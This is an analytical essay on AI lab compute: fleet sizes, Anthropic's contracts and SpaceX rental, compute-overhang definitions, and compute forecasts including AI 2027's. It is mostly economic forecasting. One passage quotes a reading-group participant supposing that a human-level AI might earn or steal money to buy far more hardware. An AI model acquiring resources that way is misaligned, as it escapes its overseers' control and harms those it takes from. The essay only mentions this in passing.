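Together, these steps give an estimate of how much of a fleet's compute might go into released models. OpenAI had 1.74 million H100e at the end of 2025, about 870,000 of them for R&D. If final training runs still got 9.6% of the R&D compute, as in 2024, they had the equivalent of 84,000 H100e running all year. At 15 to 35% of the 8-bit peak, those chips would perform between 8 × 10²⁶ and 1.8 × 10²⁷ FLOP in a year, enough to train two to four models, each with as much compute as Grok 4. At the same utilisation, the whole fleet could have trained about twenty times as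 many.

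## What a lab could use if it wanted

The figures so far describe chips that labs already have running, but a lab can also get more. Zach Stein-Perlman, who works on AI governance, argued in *Taboo "compute overhang"* (2023) that forecasters need to know "how much a lab could use if it wanted" as well as how much it uses. The same year, he described the quantity as how much more compute labs could use if they chose to, and suggested a variant, which is how much more they would use if they believed very powerful AI was near. The variant depends on how a lab's leaders would react to that belief as well as on what they are able to do.

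Neither quantity has a value until someone states a date, a budget and how much revenue the lab would give up. By next week a lab can get almost no new chips, whatever it pays. In three years it could be running chips that no factory has made yet. As a formula:

compute a lab could use by a date = chips running now + chips due by then under signed contracts + chips it could still take over, rent, or buy and install by then within its budget

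research compute it could use = that total × (1 − share kept for customers)

If a lab believed powerful AI was near, it might raise its budget and keep a smaller share of its computing power for customers, but its data centres wouldn't open much sooner.

### Moving chips from customers to research

The fastest way for a lab to get more R&D compute is to move chips it already has from serving customers to R&D. If Anthropic used about two thirds of its compute for research, training and internal work, cutting off every customer would give it 1.5 times as much R&D compute within days. OpenAI spent about half of its compute budget on R&D in 2025, so it could double its R&D compute the same way.

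Doing this has become much more expensive. Anthropic's revenue was running at about $9 billion a year at the end of 2025, so a week without customers would have cost it around $170 million. In the third quarter of 2026 it took in $17 billion, or $1.3 billion a week. Customers who were cut off might not return, and a lab without revenue would find it harder to raise money for its next chips.

Smaller steps are more realistic. Free users of Claude accounted for at most 7% of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026, so dropping them would help only a little. When its programming tool, Claude Code, became popular, Anthropic limited free use of some products and raised prices for others, The Indian Express reports. It did so to cope with demand, but the same steps would free chips for research.

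Google DeepMind has a different version of this route, because Google could give it chips from other divisions. If DeepMind had received all the chips in the internal half of Google's running stock at the end of 2025, and kept its estimated 35% of the Cloud half, it would have had about 2.3 million H100e instead of 1.58 million. Google wouldn't have had to break any cloud customer's contract, but it would have had no AI chips left for search, advertising or YouTube.

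### Taking over chips that someone else is using

In May 2026 Anthropic gained compute within weeks by renting chips that a rival lab had been using. HotHardware's *Anthropic Inks Massive SpaceX Compute Deal Ahead of $2 Trillion IPO* describes a deal for more than 300 megawatts and over 220,000 NVIDIA GPUs, at first all in Colossus 1. That site's chips equal about 280,000 H100 equivalents, nearly a quarter of the compute Anthropic had at the end of 2025.

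According to SpaceX's listing documents, quoted in Willison (2026), Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029 for capacity at both Colossus sites, with lower fees in May and June while the chips came online. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) gives the total as nearly $45 billion.

If Anthropic's monthly fee of $1.25 billion covered only Colossus 1, the price would be about $6.10 per H100e-hour, far above any market rate. So either the fee also covers many chips at Colossus 2, or Anthropic paid a large premium to get chips quickly. At the $4.40 per H100e-hour that Google reportedly pays SpaceX, the same fee would rent about 390,000 H100e.

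A takeover moves chips from one company to another without adding to the world stock. The 280,000 H100e that Anthropic gained were more than 40% of what SpaceXAI had at the end of 2025. SpaceX could spare them because it was training its next model, Grok 5, at Colossus 2. The amount a lab can gain this way is limited by what other companies will give up, particularly under Stein-Perlman's variant. A lab could outbid others for their chips if it alone believed that powerful AI was near, but if every lab believed it, few would sell at any price. Adding up what each lab could take over would then count the same chips several times.

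### Renting, buying and building

Other routes depend on how much a lab wants. Epoch AI published estimates in 2025 of what holds up a lab at each level of investment in compute, and for how long:

| What the lab must do | Investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | under $30 million | about zero |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about 6 months |
| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
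| Build a very large data centre or a power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Upgrade a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Build an advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

A lab can rent chips almost instantly only in small amounts. Google Cloud lets customers reserve up to 1,024 TPUs, well under 1% of Anthropic's fleet, a few days ahead. Buying chips takes longer. Meta waited six months for 10,000 A100s when it expanded a research cluster. The lithography company ASML needs 12 to 18 months to deliver the main equipment for a chip factory, which then has to install it and ramp up production.

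Construction times vary widely. xAI built the original Colossus in 122 days, while a project of that size usually takes one to two years. Meta expects to finish Hyperion, a campus of more than 1.5 gigawatts, in late 2029 or 2030, four to five years after construction started. Large campuses open one building at a time, so a lab can use part of a campus long before all of it is finished.

Epoch AI's rule of thumb is that the lead time grows by about a year for every tenfold increase in compute, though the rule is loose, since later in the same essay it uses eight months as its central figure. It argues that longer lead times will slow the growth of labs' compute. Investors are unlikely to pay for a thousandfold expansion at once, because the returns are so uncertain. They would rather pay for a tenfold expansion and see whether it makes money before deciding on the next. The longer each project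 takes, the longer they have to wait before making that decision.

At the time of Epoch AI's analysis, OpenAI had perhaps $15 billion worth of compute, and the stock was growing 2.2-fold a year. At that pace it would be worth $1 trillion around 2030, but Epoch AI thinks longer lead times would push the date to about 2035. A simple calculation roughly reproduces this delay. Going from $15 billion to $1 trillion takes a little over five 2.2-fold increases. Each increase lengthens the lead time by about 0.34 years (the base-10 logarithm of 2.2), so the five increases are delayed by 0.34, 0.68, 1.02, 1.36 and 1.7 years, or about five years in total.

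Growth in compute spending hasn't slowed yet. OpenAI planned to triple its compute spending in 2026. Anthropic's compute and infrastructure expenses in the third quarter were up 382% on a year earlier, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026). Investors also haven't waited for each project to pay off. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind a building programme that Anthropic announced when its revenue was below $9 billion a year. Lenders provided much of the money before revenue took off.

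Overlapping orders are a real problem for the argument about cautious investors, because they let a lab keep growing even if each order takes two years to fill. But the lenders financing Anthropic's TPUs were cautious in other ways. They release the $34.5 billion in about 16 stages as the racks arrive, and Broadcom has promised to cover most of their losses if Anthropic stops paying. They charged 5.75% interest on the largest part of the debt that Broadcom backs and 8.5% on the part it doesn't. The argument about construction times still holds, because much of the capacity that opened in 2026 came from projects already under way when Epoch AI made its forecast.

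### Time and money at Anthropic

Anthropic's experience in 2026 suggests that over a year or so, a lab is limited more by time than by money. The company says in its prospectus that its customers have consistently wanted more than its available compute could provide. Yet according to the prospectus, as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion by the end of June and still had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments. That would have paid for more than three years of compute at its third-quarter rate.

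Hindustan Times reports that Anthropic usually books most of its capacity 12 to 18 months ahead. The chips it had in the autumn of 2026 therefore depended largely on how much demand its executives had expected in the spring and summer of 2025, and they underestimated it. In December 2025 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, spoke of a "cone of uncertainty" so wide that mistakes were hard to avoid.

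Twelve to 18 months is shorter than Epoch AI's table suggests for a company spending at this rate, partly because Anthropic joins projects that others have started. Former cryptocurrency miners such as TeraWulf and Hut 8 already have land and grid connections, which take the longest to get. Anthropic also buys chips and cooling systems itself, so they are ready when a building is, and spreads its orders across several developers who build at the same time.

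Local shortages still delay data-centre construction. In upstate New York, TeraWulf competed for electricians with the builders of a football stadium and had to bring in workers from elsewhere at extra cost. Anthropic lowered the minimum size of site it would consider to 200 megawatts, then began considering sites of 50 megawatts, with batteries and natural gas supplementing the power. Tom Brown, its chief compute officer, said in September that power and labour were in "huge shortage".

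Anthropic bought $5 billion of short-term capacity in the third quarter and blamed the high cost for most of its return to an operating loss. The SpaceX rental may account for much of the $5 billion, since three months at the May price would cost $3.75 billion. A lab can therefore get more compute quickly, but only if it pays a high price and someone has chips to spare.

### Why $895 billion is not an amount of compute

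Anthropic reported $895.4 billion of commitments on 2 November, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. An update eight days later raised the total to $900.9 billion, with $70.7 billion due in the year to September 2027, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude's Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). That is less than 8% of the total. About half is due after 2030, and the last payments are due in 2045.

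Converting the first year's $70.7 billion into chips requires a rental price. At mid-2026 prices of $1.30 to $2.10 per H100e-hour, that sum would rent between 3.8 and 6.2 million H100e for the whole year. At $4.40, it would rent 1.8 million. The later payments are harder to convert because nobody knows what a unit of computing power will cost in 2035.

The total can also include the same capacity twice. Anthropic leases TPU racks under one set of contracts and the buildings to put them in under another. Epoch AI found $34.5 billion of debt for more than a gigawatt of TPUs and $15.2 billion for five data centres with room for 1.43 gigawatts. Adding the two capacities would give nearly 2.5 gigawatts, but usable compute requires both chips and a building to run them in.

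With enough detail, dollar figures can give a fair estimate of computing capacity. Anthropic owes about $161.2 billion in rent on TPU equipment from Broadcom. If a gigawatt of this equipment costs $34.5 billion, the leases cover about 4.7 gigawatts. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* mentions an agreement with Google and Broadcom for a similar amount, 5 gigawatts of TPUs.

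The same calculation fails for Amazon. Anthropic has promised Amazon at least $110 billion over ten years, and Amazon has offered up to 5 gigawatts. That is $2.2 billion a year per gigawatt, compared with $6.4 billion for the Broadcom rent on 5 gigawatts, spread over five years and excluding buildings and electricity. Amazon's chips are cheap, but probably not cheap enough to explain the gap. The $110 billion is the least Anthropic can pay and the 5 gigawatts is the most it can get, so dividing one by the other may not give the actual price.

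Nor are all the commitments equally firm:

| Supplier | Amount | Can Anthropic leave? |
|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | about $161 billion | only after a default |
| Google | at least $121 billion | only if Google seriously breaks the contract |
| SpaceX | up to $120.5 billion | yes, at 90 days' notice from early 2027 |
| Amazon | at least $110 billion | only if Amazon seriously breaks the contract |
| Microsoft | at least $45 billion | only if Microsoft seriously breaks the contract or fails to deliver |

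Infobae's *Anthropic se comprometió a gastar USD 895.000 millones en centros de datos* (2026) reports that $213.8 billion of the $895 billion, or 24%, is subject to termination rights or to conditions such as financing, finished buildings and official approval. An earlier draft of the prospectus covered $518 billion of spending with six partners. CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals that cannot be canceled* similarly puts the non-cancellable part of that spending, including sums owed regardless of use, at about 80%.

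The $895.4 billion excludes some likely capacity. National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* (2026) notes another $150 billion to $175 billion of possible payments under deals without fixed amounts. Most of this is for Google chips that Anthropic expects to receive between 2028 and 2031.

The SpaceX deal matters most for the next year or two. Its maximum value grew from $45 billion in May to $84.5 billion in the draft that Reuters saw in September and $120.5 billion in October. Tom's Hardware puts the cost at about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered everything, which SpaceX expected to do in December 2026. That is about $37 billion a year, or about half of all the payments due in the year to September 2027. SpaceX can give notice too, so a large part of the computing power Anthropic could use in late 2027 depends on whether SpaceX, a competitor, still wants to rent it out.

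### A week, a year and three years

Anthropic at the end of 2025 is a good example because one can compare the one-year answer with what happened. It starts with 1.19 million H100e, and about two thirds of that is assumed to be for R&D.

The lab can't add a meaningful number of chips within a week, so its total stays at 1.19 million H100e. If it stops serving customers, it can use all of that for R&D, up from about 790,000 H100e.

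The best guide to how much computing power a lab could have at the end of 2026 is how much Anthropic managed to get. It was signing every deal it could find, so the more than 3.5 gigawatts it expected can't be far below what was possible at prices it would accept. If the 3.5 gigawatts is IT power, it equals 3.0 to 3.7 million H100e, as calculated in an earlier section. Another $20 billion a year would rent about 520,000 more H100e at $4.40 per H100e-hour, if someone gave them up.

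For the end of 2028, one has to guess both the gigawatts and the chips. Anthropic aimed to double its capacity in 2027, to around 7 gigawatts. A cautious case has this arriving a year late and filled with chips no more efficient than NVIDIA's GB200, at 1.2 million H100e per gigawatt:

3.0 million + 3.5 GW × 1.2 million = 7.2 million H100e

A generous case has capacity doubling again in 2028, to 14 gigawatts, with everything added after 2026 as efficient as NVIDIA's Rubin:

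3.7 million + 10.5 GW × 3.5 million = about 40 million H100e

Suppliers' plans are large enough for the generous case. 22V Research (2026), an investment research firm, understood from a Broadcom conference call that Anthropic would want 5 gigawatts in 2027 and 10 in 2028. Broadcom alone would then be supplying 15 gigawatts by the end of 2028 if those are yearly additions, or 10 if the second figure includes the first. World chip sales would also leave room for the generous case. If they keep growing 2.5-fold a year, makers will have sold about 340 million H100e by the end of 2028, and the 40 million in the generous case would be 12% of that.

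| By | Total Anthropic could have running | R&D, if customers keep a third | R&D, if customers get nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| One week | 1.19 million | 0.79 million | 1.19 million |
| End of 2026 | 3.0–3.7 million | 2.0–2.5 million | 3.0–3.7 million |
| End of 2028 | 7–40 million | 5–27 million | 7–40 million |

The last column is unrealistic for 2028. A lab that gives up revenue could use more computing power next week, but it would have less in three years because it couldn't pay for as much. Anthropic could live off its savings for a few months without customers, but it couldn't pay for 14 gigawatts that way. It expected to raise $84.6 billion from its stock-market listing and a private sale of shares. With its existing cash, that makes a little over $215 billion, less than half of the $447.5 billion it owes by the end of 2030.

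The three-year range is also nearly sixfold, and uncertainty about chip efficiency contributes more to it than uncertainty about power capacity. If all 14 gigawatts arrived but the new chips were only as efficient as the GB200, the total would be about 16 million H100e instead of 40 million. Much of the new capacity will be TPUs and Trainiums, and outsiders don't yet know how efficient the coming generations of those chips will be.

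### Has the gap shrunk since 2023?

Stein-Perlman estimated that in April 2023 the compute for a language model's final training run cost around $40 million. The largest technology companies were each worth about a trillion dollars, 25,000 times as much. He expected labs to spend far more within a few years, which would leave them less room to expand quickly. Some people call that room a compute overhang, though the term has several other meanings.

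Spending did rise. GPT-4.5's final run cost around $390 million in 2024. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic was spending $40 billion a year on compute. If two thirds of that went to R&D, and a tenth of the R&D spending went to final runs, as at OpenAI in 2024, its final runs would cost about $2.6 billion a year. At the top of its planned share price range, Anthropic would be worth about $1.02 trillion, roughly 390 times that yearly cost. By this measure the gap is about a sixtieth of what it was, or somewhat more if several models share the $2.6 billion.

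Growth in computing power is a better measure of what a lab could spend soon than market value, which was never a good one. OpenAI's compute grew about 17-fold in the two years after the end of 2023, so it had room to grow at least that much. Anthropic's grew 14- to 18-fold between the end of 2024 and the end of 2026, if it reached its target. From the end of 2026 to the end of 2028, the cautious and generous cases give growth of only 2- to 11-fold. The room to grow over two years has therefore probably shrunk, but the evidence for this consists of plans and guesses about 2028. The labs' growth up to 2026 shows no sign of this.

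A lab like Anthropic can add almost no chips within a few weeks because it already takes nearly everything it can get. It has much more room to reallocate the chips already in its fleet. GPT-5's final training run used less compute than GPT-4.5's, although OpenAI's fleet grew 4.5-fold in 2025, so the gap between one training run and the whole fleet widened that year. Epoch AI thought in 2025 that even if labs' total compute grew more slowly, they could keep increasing training compute fivefold a year for another year or two by giving training a larger share. Labs would first have to make a single run work across several sites and, in Anthropic's case, across chips from different makers. Otherwise, the run would be limited to the largest group of matching chips in one place.

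## Why a lab's compute may matter more than world supply: the argument and the objections

Stein-Perlman wrote that forecasts and decisions depend on how much hardware is in use and how much a lab could use, "not the global supply of hardware". He made this claim in brackets, at the end of a reply to a reader of *Taboo "compute overhang"*, which he had written because AI researchers were using that term in several incompatible ways and he wanted them to define it or drop it. When he asked some friends what "hardware overhang" meant, they most often said that enough hardware for human-level AI already exists. The reader asked why he thought that idea was useless. He replied that with good enough methods, people could train human-level AI on very little hardware, so the amount of hardware means nothing until you say how good the methods are.

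He gave no separate argument for this last point. His preceding point about methods doesn't support it, since a better method makes everyone's chips more useful, including the lab's. Testing the claim therefore requires working out an argument for it. The disputed term is a good place to start, because its meanings call for different counts of chips.

### What people mean by a compute overhang

*Why We Need Friendly AI* (Muehlhauser and Bostrom, 2014) uses "overhang" to mean hardware that accumulates before the software to use it exists. In its scenario, chips keep getting cheaper for years while nobody can work out how to program general intelligence. When somebody does, there is a vast amount of cheap computing power to run it on, and copies of the AI could soon outnumber people. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, defines the term in much the same way in *Hardware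 overhang*. In the opposite case, the software arrives while hardware is still expensive, so the first powerful AIs are rare.

Bostrom also used the idea in his book *Superintelligence*. According to the summary in *Superintelligence 27*, from an online reading group, faster hardware progress would probably lead to a larger overhang and so a faster "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself.

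Stein-Perlman preferred to say that an overhang exists to the extent that labs could quickly scale up the largest training runs. He used a similar definition later in 2023, in AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*, based on what leading labs could quickly do "if they wanted to and were allowed to". He proposed measuring the overhang in orders of magnitude. If the largest run so far used 10²⁶ FLOP and a lab could quickly do one using 10²⁸, the overhang would be two orders of magnitude.

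Some commenters thought he was discarding something useful. One argued that it matters a great deal whether the world is one or two easy insights away from building AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do whatever people can) on a much smaller budget than today's largest training runs. This commenter proposed the term "pre-AGI overhang" for a situation in which someone could find an algorithm good enough for AGI before training runs reach the largest attainable size, and "post-AGI overhang" for the extra intelligence that better software could get from the same amount of compute once AGI exists.

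Another commenter used "overhang" to cover several questions, including whether a couple of hackers in a garage could make a breakthrough, whether chip controls would change the course of AI, and how much cheaper it is to run an advanced model than to build it.

| What "overhang" means | Chips to count |
|---|---|
| Many copies of a powerful AI could run as soon as the software exists | all running chips that their owners could switch to it |
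| Enough hardware for human-level AI already exists | no fixed answer until someone specifies the methods |
| Labs could quickly scale up their largest training runs | what each leading lab could use |
| An insight could make AGI possible before training runs reach their largest attainable size | the most that one project could assemble |
| Better software could get more intelligence from the same chips after AGI | the chips that built the AGI |

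Much of the disagreement about world supply comes from this choice of definition. Someone worried about millions of copies of an AI needs to know how many chips there are, whoever owns them, while someone worried that a lab will suddenly train a much larger model needs to know how much compute that lab can get. Stein-Perlman preferred the definition about training, so it is fairly natural that he dismissed world supply.

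### The argument, premise by premise

A sympathetic reader could build the argument like this:

1. Particular labs make the most capable AI models.
2. A lab's progress depends on the chips it can direct, now or in the near future.
3. Most of the world's chips are committed to other uses.
4. So world supply changes the course of AI only through what labs use or could use.

Stein-Perlman wrote something close to the premise about the chips a lab can direct. The conclusion here is a more careful version of his, since he dismissed world supply outright. The premises about who makes the best models and what the rest of the world's chips are doing are additions, since he mentioned neither.

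The safest premise is that particular labs make the best models. Training Grok 4 took the equivalent of about 100,000 H100s, and few organisations have that many.

The premise about a lab's own chips is also plausible. Andrew Dai left Google expecting that his project would get too little computing power there, even though Google owned more AI chips than any other company.

Chips aren't sufficient for progress, though. In *Cruxes for overhang*, Stein-Perlman asks how much weaker than GPT-4 a model trained in 2018 with the same compute would have been. He also asks whether a lab could quickly do a 10²⁸ FLOP training run, twenty times the size of Grok 4's, without wasting most of the extra compute. He didn't know either answer. If labs can't make good use of a sudden increase in chips, then the amount of compute a lab could use overstates how fast it could progress.

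The five leading labs probably used 38 to 47% of the running stock at the end of 2025, so most chips were committed elsewhere, but only by a small margin. The argument doesn't strictly need this premise, but it explains why the choice between the labs' total and the world's makes a large practical difference. If the labs used every chip in the world, the two totals would be equal and a forecaster could use either.

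The main gap in the argument is the step from labs' progress to "the course of AI", which depends on an unstated assumption that what matters is who makes better models and when. How many copies of a model are running, and who is running them, can matter just as much. Several of the objections attack this assumption.

### The ceiling and the price

Labs can't use more chips than exist. Epoch AI argues that if Anthropic and OpenAI keep growing faster than the rest of the industry, within a few years they will run out of chips to take over from other users. After that, their growth would follow the growth of chip production.

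This objection does little to weaken the argument. A limited chip supply affects a lab by limiting how much compute it could use, and the conclusion already allows for that. But the objection is a good reason not to ignore world supply, because nobody can estimate how much compute a lab could use in 2028 without looking at world chip production.

The ceiling also limits the labs' combined computing power well before it limits any one lab's. Anthropic's generous case for 2028 takes only 12% of all the computing power sold by then. If all five labs had as much, they would need 59% of the computing power sold, and an even larger share of the computing power running. Five forecasts could therefore each look reasonable but be impossible together.

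World supply also affects the price of chips. The price of renting chips rose roughly 30% in early 2026, and Epoch AI thinks Anthropic and OpenAI are the most likely cause. After a 30% rise, a fixed budget rents 23% fewer chips. A lab with a three-year contract pays the higher price only when it adds capacity or renews.

### Running a model on other people's chips

Once a model exists, it can run on chips its maker has never used. A reader of *Cruxes for overhang* pointed out that GPT-4 probably took about 10,000 GPUs to train but could run on about eight. The training cluster alone could therefore run about 1,250 copies, and each copy can usually serve many users at once.

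The same reader expected the mismatch to grow. Developers usually train a larger model on more data, so a model three times the size takes about nine times as much computing to train but only three times as much to run. If the developer builds a cluster nine times as large to finish training in the same time, that cluster can run three times as many copies of the new model as the old cluster could run of the old model.

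World supply matters most when people outside the lab obtain the model's weights, the numbers that training has adjusted. At eight H100s per copy, OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025 could have run about 220,000 copies, while all the chips running in the world could have run 1.5 to 2 million. These figures are only illustrative, because current models differ in size and memory needs. A reply on the AI Impacts blog accepted the main point that a single training run could produce a capability nobody had before, which anyone with the weights could then run many times over.

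Developers often publish their models' weights, which lets others run the models on their own chips. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* put open-weight models six to seven months behind closed ones in cyber capabilities. Thieves could shorten that delay by stealing a closed model's weights. A forecaster who wants to know how many hacking agents will be at work next summer therefore needs to count more than the chips that OpenAI and Anthropic use.

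One reply is that the world's chips would already be in use when a new model arrived. In *Superintelligence 6*, another discussion from the reading group on Bostrom's book, one participant doubted that cheap and helpful hardware would still be unused when human-level AI arrived, because developers would already have used it to make up for weaker software. Another answered that a human-level AI might be able to earn or steal the money for much more hardware than its predecessors had.

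The first participant was right that chips are not sitting idle. Google and Meta are using theirs heavily, and companies are paying high prices for more. But AI Impacts' definition of an overhang requires only that owners can divert their chips, and they could move chips from advertising systems to a new model if it would earn them more.

Someone who steals a model, like a lab, can run only as many copies as they have chips for. The claim could cover them if it referred to the chips available to whoever runs the model. If the weights are published, anyone with a chip could in principle run the model, and the total available to all these users approaches the whole running stock of chips.

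### Governments and small developers

A government could pool chips that now belong to many companies. The commenter who defined a pre-AGI overhang had something like this in mind, since the definition compares the effort needed for AGI with a Manhattan Project. About 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 ended up in the United States. If the country also had 72% of a running stock of 16 million H100e at the end of 2025, its government could in theory have taken control of 11.5 million, six to seven times what OpenAI used.

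To pool these chips, the government would have had to shut down much of the country's cloud computing, and a single training run might not have been able to use such a scattered mixture of chips well. The pool would still be worth a lot, because separate experiments and copies of finished models could run on it without this problem. The relevant amount is what one government could reach, which depends on the chips within its borders. That amount is less than the world total for any government and, for this one, more than any single lab's fleet.

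Another objection is that the leading labs' advantage in chips may matter less over time. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) argues that models trained on small budgets will keep improving and come close to the best ones, because each further increase in training compute brings a smaller improvement.

A developer with 1,000 H100e, running at 40% of their peak, would need about 20 years to do the computing that went into Grok 4. If better algorithms cut the compute needed for a model of that quality by two-thirds each year (an illustrative rate), then three years later the same chips could train an equally good model in about nine months.

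The leading labs would have the better algorithms too. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes an "access effect", in which more developers can reach a given level of performance, and a "performance effect", in which every developer can make a better model than before with the same investment. The largest investors can therefore still be the first to reach a new capability, even as older capabilities spread.

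That answers part of the objection. The labs with the most compute are still the ones to watch to forecast who will first reach a dangerous capability, but forecasting how many people will have it three years later requires knowing how many developers have 1,000 chips, or 10,000. World supply doesn't provide that number either, because the total would be two million H100e whether one lab had them all or 2,000 developers had 1,000 each.

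### Which figure is easier to know

World supply is easier to measure than a lab's compute, and the figures are more up to date. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists an estimate of TPU shipments from July to September 2026 that came out on 4 November, while Epoch AI's estimates of the compute labs were using in December 2025 didn't come out until September 2026.

A forecast of OpenAI's compute based on world supply also needs OpenAI's share of that supply, which changes. This is a problem even when the estimate of world supply is good and the estimate of the lab's compute is poor, so that someone might reasonably prefer the first. Suppose a forecaster knew that OpenAI had 386,000 H100e at the end of 2024 and expected its fleet to grow as fast as the world stock, which tripled in 2025. They would have predicted 1.16 million H100e for the end of 2025. Epoch AI's estimate is 1.74 million, and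 even the bottom of its 90% interval is 1.25 million.

So an uncertain estimate of the lab's own compute was more useful than a precise estimate of world supply, at least for OpenAI that year. The same might not be true for DeepMind or Meta's lab, because estimates of their compute depend on guessing how the parent company divides its chips. World figures are also useful for checking lab estimates. If the estimates for all the labs add up to more than the chips running in the world, at least one of them is wrong.

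### Better algorithms

LessWrong's *Computing Overhang*, a wiki page on a forum about AI and rationality, defines an overhang as a situation where new algorithms use existing computing power far more efficiently. In its example, computers became 43 million times faster at solving a standard production-planning problem between 1988 and 2003. Better hardware contributed a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms a factor of 43,000, so someone who counted only the hardware would have missed most of the improvement.

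This is an objection to relying on any count of chips, including a count of the chips a lab uses. Stein-Perlman was making this point when he added his remark about world supply. It favours neither labs' compute nor world supply in general, but it can favour one in a particular case, depending on who knows about the algorithm.

If, by the end of 2025, OpenAI had secretly found a way to train models with a tenth of the computing power, its 1.74 million H100e could have done as much training as 17.4 million with the old method. That is more than all the AI chips then running in the world. If OpenAI had published the method, everybody's chips would have become ten times as useful for training, so other companies' chips would have mattered more and OpenAI's advantage in chips would have been the same as before. A secret discovery therefore makes it more important to know how much computing power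 the lab has.

Some people have used world supply to argue for building AI faster. They say that if the smartest AIs always need a large part of the world's hardware, no breakthrough can suddenly release thousands of them. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave this as a reason for speed in 2023 and then rushed to build far more hardware, according to *Isn’t it important to race ahead because of “hardware overhang”?*, an article on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book about AI risk, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The article also disputes the argument itself. An AI that needs much of the world's hardware might be smart enough to find algorithms that let a thousand AIs run in its place. And when a lab finishes training a model, it can use the training chips to run copies.

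The second reply is stronger because it requires no breakthrough. GPT-4's training cluster could have run more than a thousand copies of the model without added chips. The lab's own chips are enough to suddenly increase the number of AIs, even if all other chips in the world are already busy with other AI work.

### Doubling one and fixing the other

Suppose the number of AI chips running in the world doubles from 16 million to 32 million H100e, while every leading lab keeps the chips it has. The new chips go to advertisers, small AI companies and people who run open-weight models. The leading labs' next models would probably come out at about the same time and be about as good as they would have been without the new chips. Many more copies of open-weight models could run, and small developers could train larger models.

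The labs' options would change unless something prevented them from using the new chips. With so much extra capacity, rental prices would probably fall, and a lab could expand within weeks. The labs' position would stay the same only if the compute available to them stayed fixed, along with the compute they use. A law against larger training runs could roughly achieve this while chip makers kept producing chips.

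In the debate over pausing AI development, a commenter on the AI Impacts blog thought AI might be unusual among technologies because its bottleneck could be computing power, which will keep getting cheaper whether or not the leading labs pause. In a comment on *Against argument from overhang risk*, a reader imagined a three-year pause in which NVIDIA releases three new generations of chips, each four times as good as the last. A billion dollars would then buy 64 times as much computing power as before the pause.

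That is a large exaggeration if past trends continue. Epoch AI finds that AI chips have become about 30% more cost-effective per year, or 2.2 times over three years. The number of chips could grow much faster than that, but probably not at its present rate. The leading labs use more than a third of the chips in operation and have been among the fastest-growing customers, so chip makers would sell fewer chips if those labs couldn't use additional ones.

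A backlog of chips wouldn't necessarily cause a jump when the pause ended, either. In *Cruxes for overhang*, Stein-Perlman says it would cause one only if the restriction ended suddenly and labs could catch up with where they would have been. He doubts they could catch up completely. A lab learns from each training run, so a 10²⁸ FLOP run would go better if the lab had done a 10²⁷ FLOP run a year earlier. During a pause, labs would also miss the revenue, staff and research tools that better models bring.

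To double its compute at the end of 2025 while world supply stayed fixed, OpenAI would have needed another 1.74 million H100e, about 12% of the running chips it wasn't already using. It could then have run twice as many experiments, but world supply figures wouldn't have changed. Anthropic's takeover of Colossus 1 also increased one lab's compute without adding to world supply, on a smaller scale.

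If all five leading labs had doubled their compute at once, they would have used 76% of a running stock of 16 million, or 95% if only 12 million were running. A second doubling would have been impossible without new chips. World supply could therefore be of very little use in forecasting OpenAI's compute for the next year, while still setting a fairly tight limit on the five labs' combined compute.

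### Amending the claim

Stein-Perlman's claim holds for the question he seems to have had in mind, which is how fast a leading lab could improve its models over the next year or two. For that question, the compute the lab uses and could use is the right thing to estimate, even with wide error ranges. World supply is a poor substitute because a lab's share of it can change a lot in a year.

For longer forecasts, or forecasts about all the leading labs together, "not the global supply" is too strong, because world chip production limits how much compute the labs could use. The word "lab" is too narrow when other people can run the model or when a government might pool chips. A better version of the claim would be that forecasters should ask how much compute the people relevant to their question could put to the relevant use by a given date. For a closed model, those people are mostly at one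 lab and its cloud partners. If anyone can download the model, they could be almost anywhere, so the world's stock of running chips is a sensible starting point.

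## How the figures enter forecasts of AI progress

A lab's compute equals the world stock of chips multiplied by the lab's share of it. Over any period, the growth factors therefore multiply:

growth of a lab's compute = growth of the world stock × growth of the lab's share

In 2025 the world stock of AI compute tripled and OpenAI's compute grew 4.5-fold, so OpenAI's share grew 1.5-fold. Forecasters who estimate a lab's compute from world supply therefore have to forecast the lab's share as well. Those who forecast the lab's compute directly can divide it by world supply to check that the implied share is possible.

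### AI 2027's compute forecast

In April 2025 a group of forecasters published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over most AI research during 2027 and far surpasses people by the end of that year. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) estimates how much hardware the leading lab would have by then.

Dean expected chips of a given size to become 1.35 times as powerful each year, and makers to produce 1.65 times as much chip area. Together, these make world compute grow about 2.25-fold a year. AI chips took up at most 3% of the most advanced production lines at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of them, so factory capacity wasn't the limit. The limits were fast memory and the advanced packaging that joins memory to processor. Dean thought makers could double their capacity for both each year, but that newer designs would be harder to build, which cuts the growth in chip area to about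 1.65-fold.

The leading lab's share was to grow 1.5-fold a year. From the end of 2024 to the end of 2027, that gives:

(2.25 × 1.5)³ = 3.4³ = about 40-fold

The leading lab's 40-fold growth is correct only if the count starts in December 2024. Dean counts the world stock's tenfold growth from March 2025, and at the same rate as before, the lab would grow about 29-fold in the 33 months from that date. The lab goes from 460,000 H100e to between 15 and 20 million, out of a world stock of 100 million.

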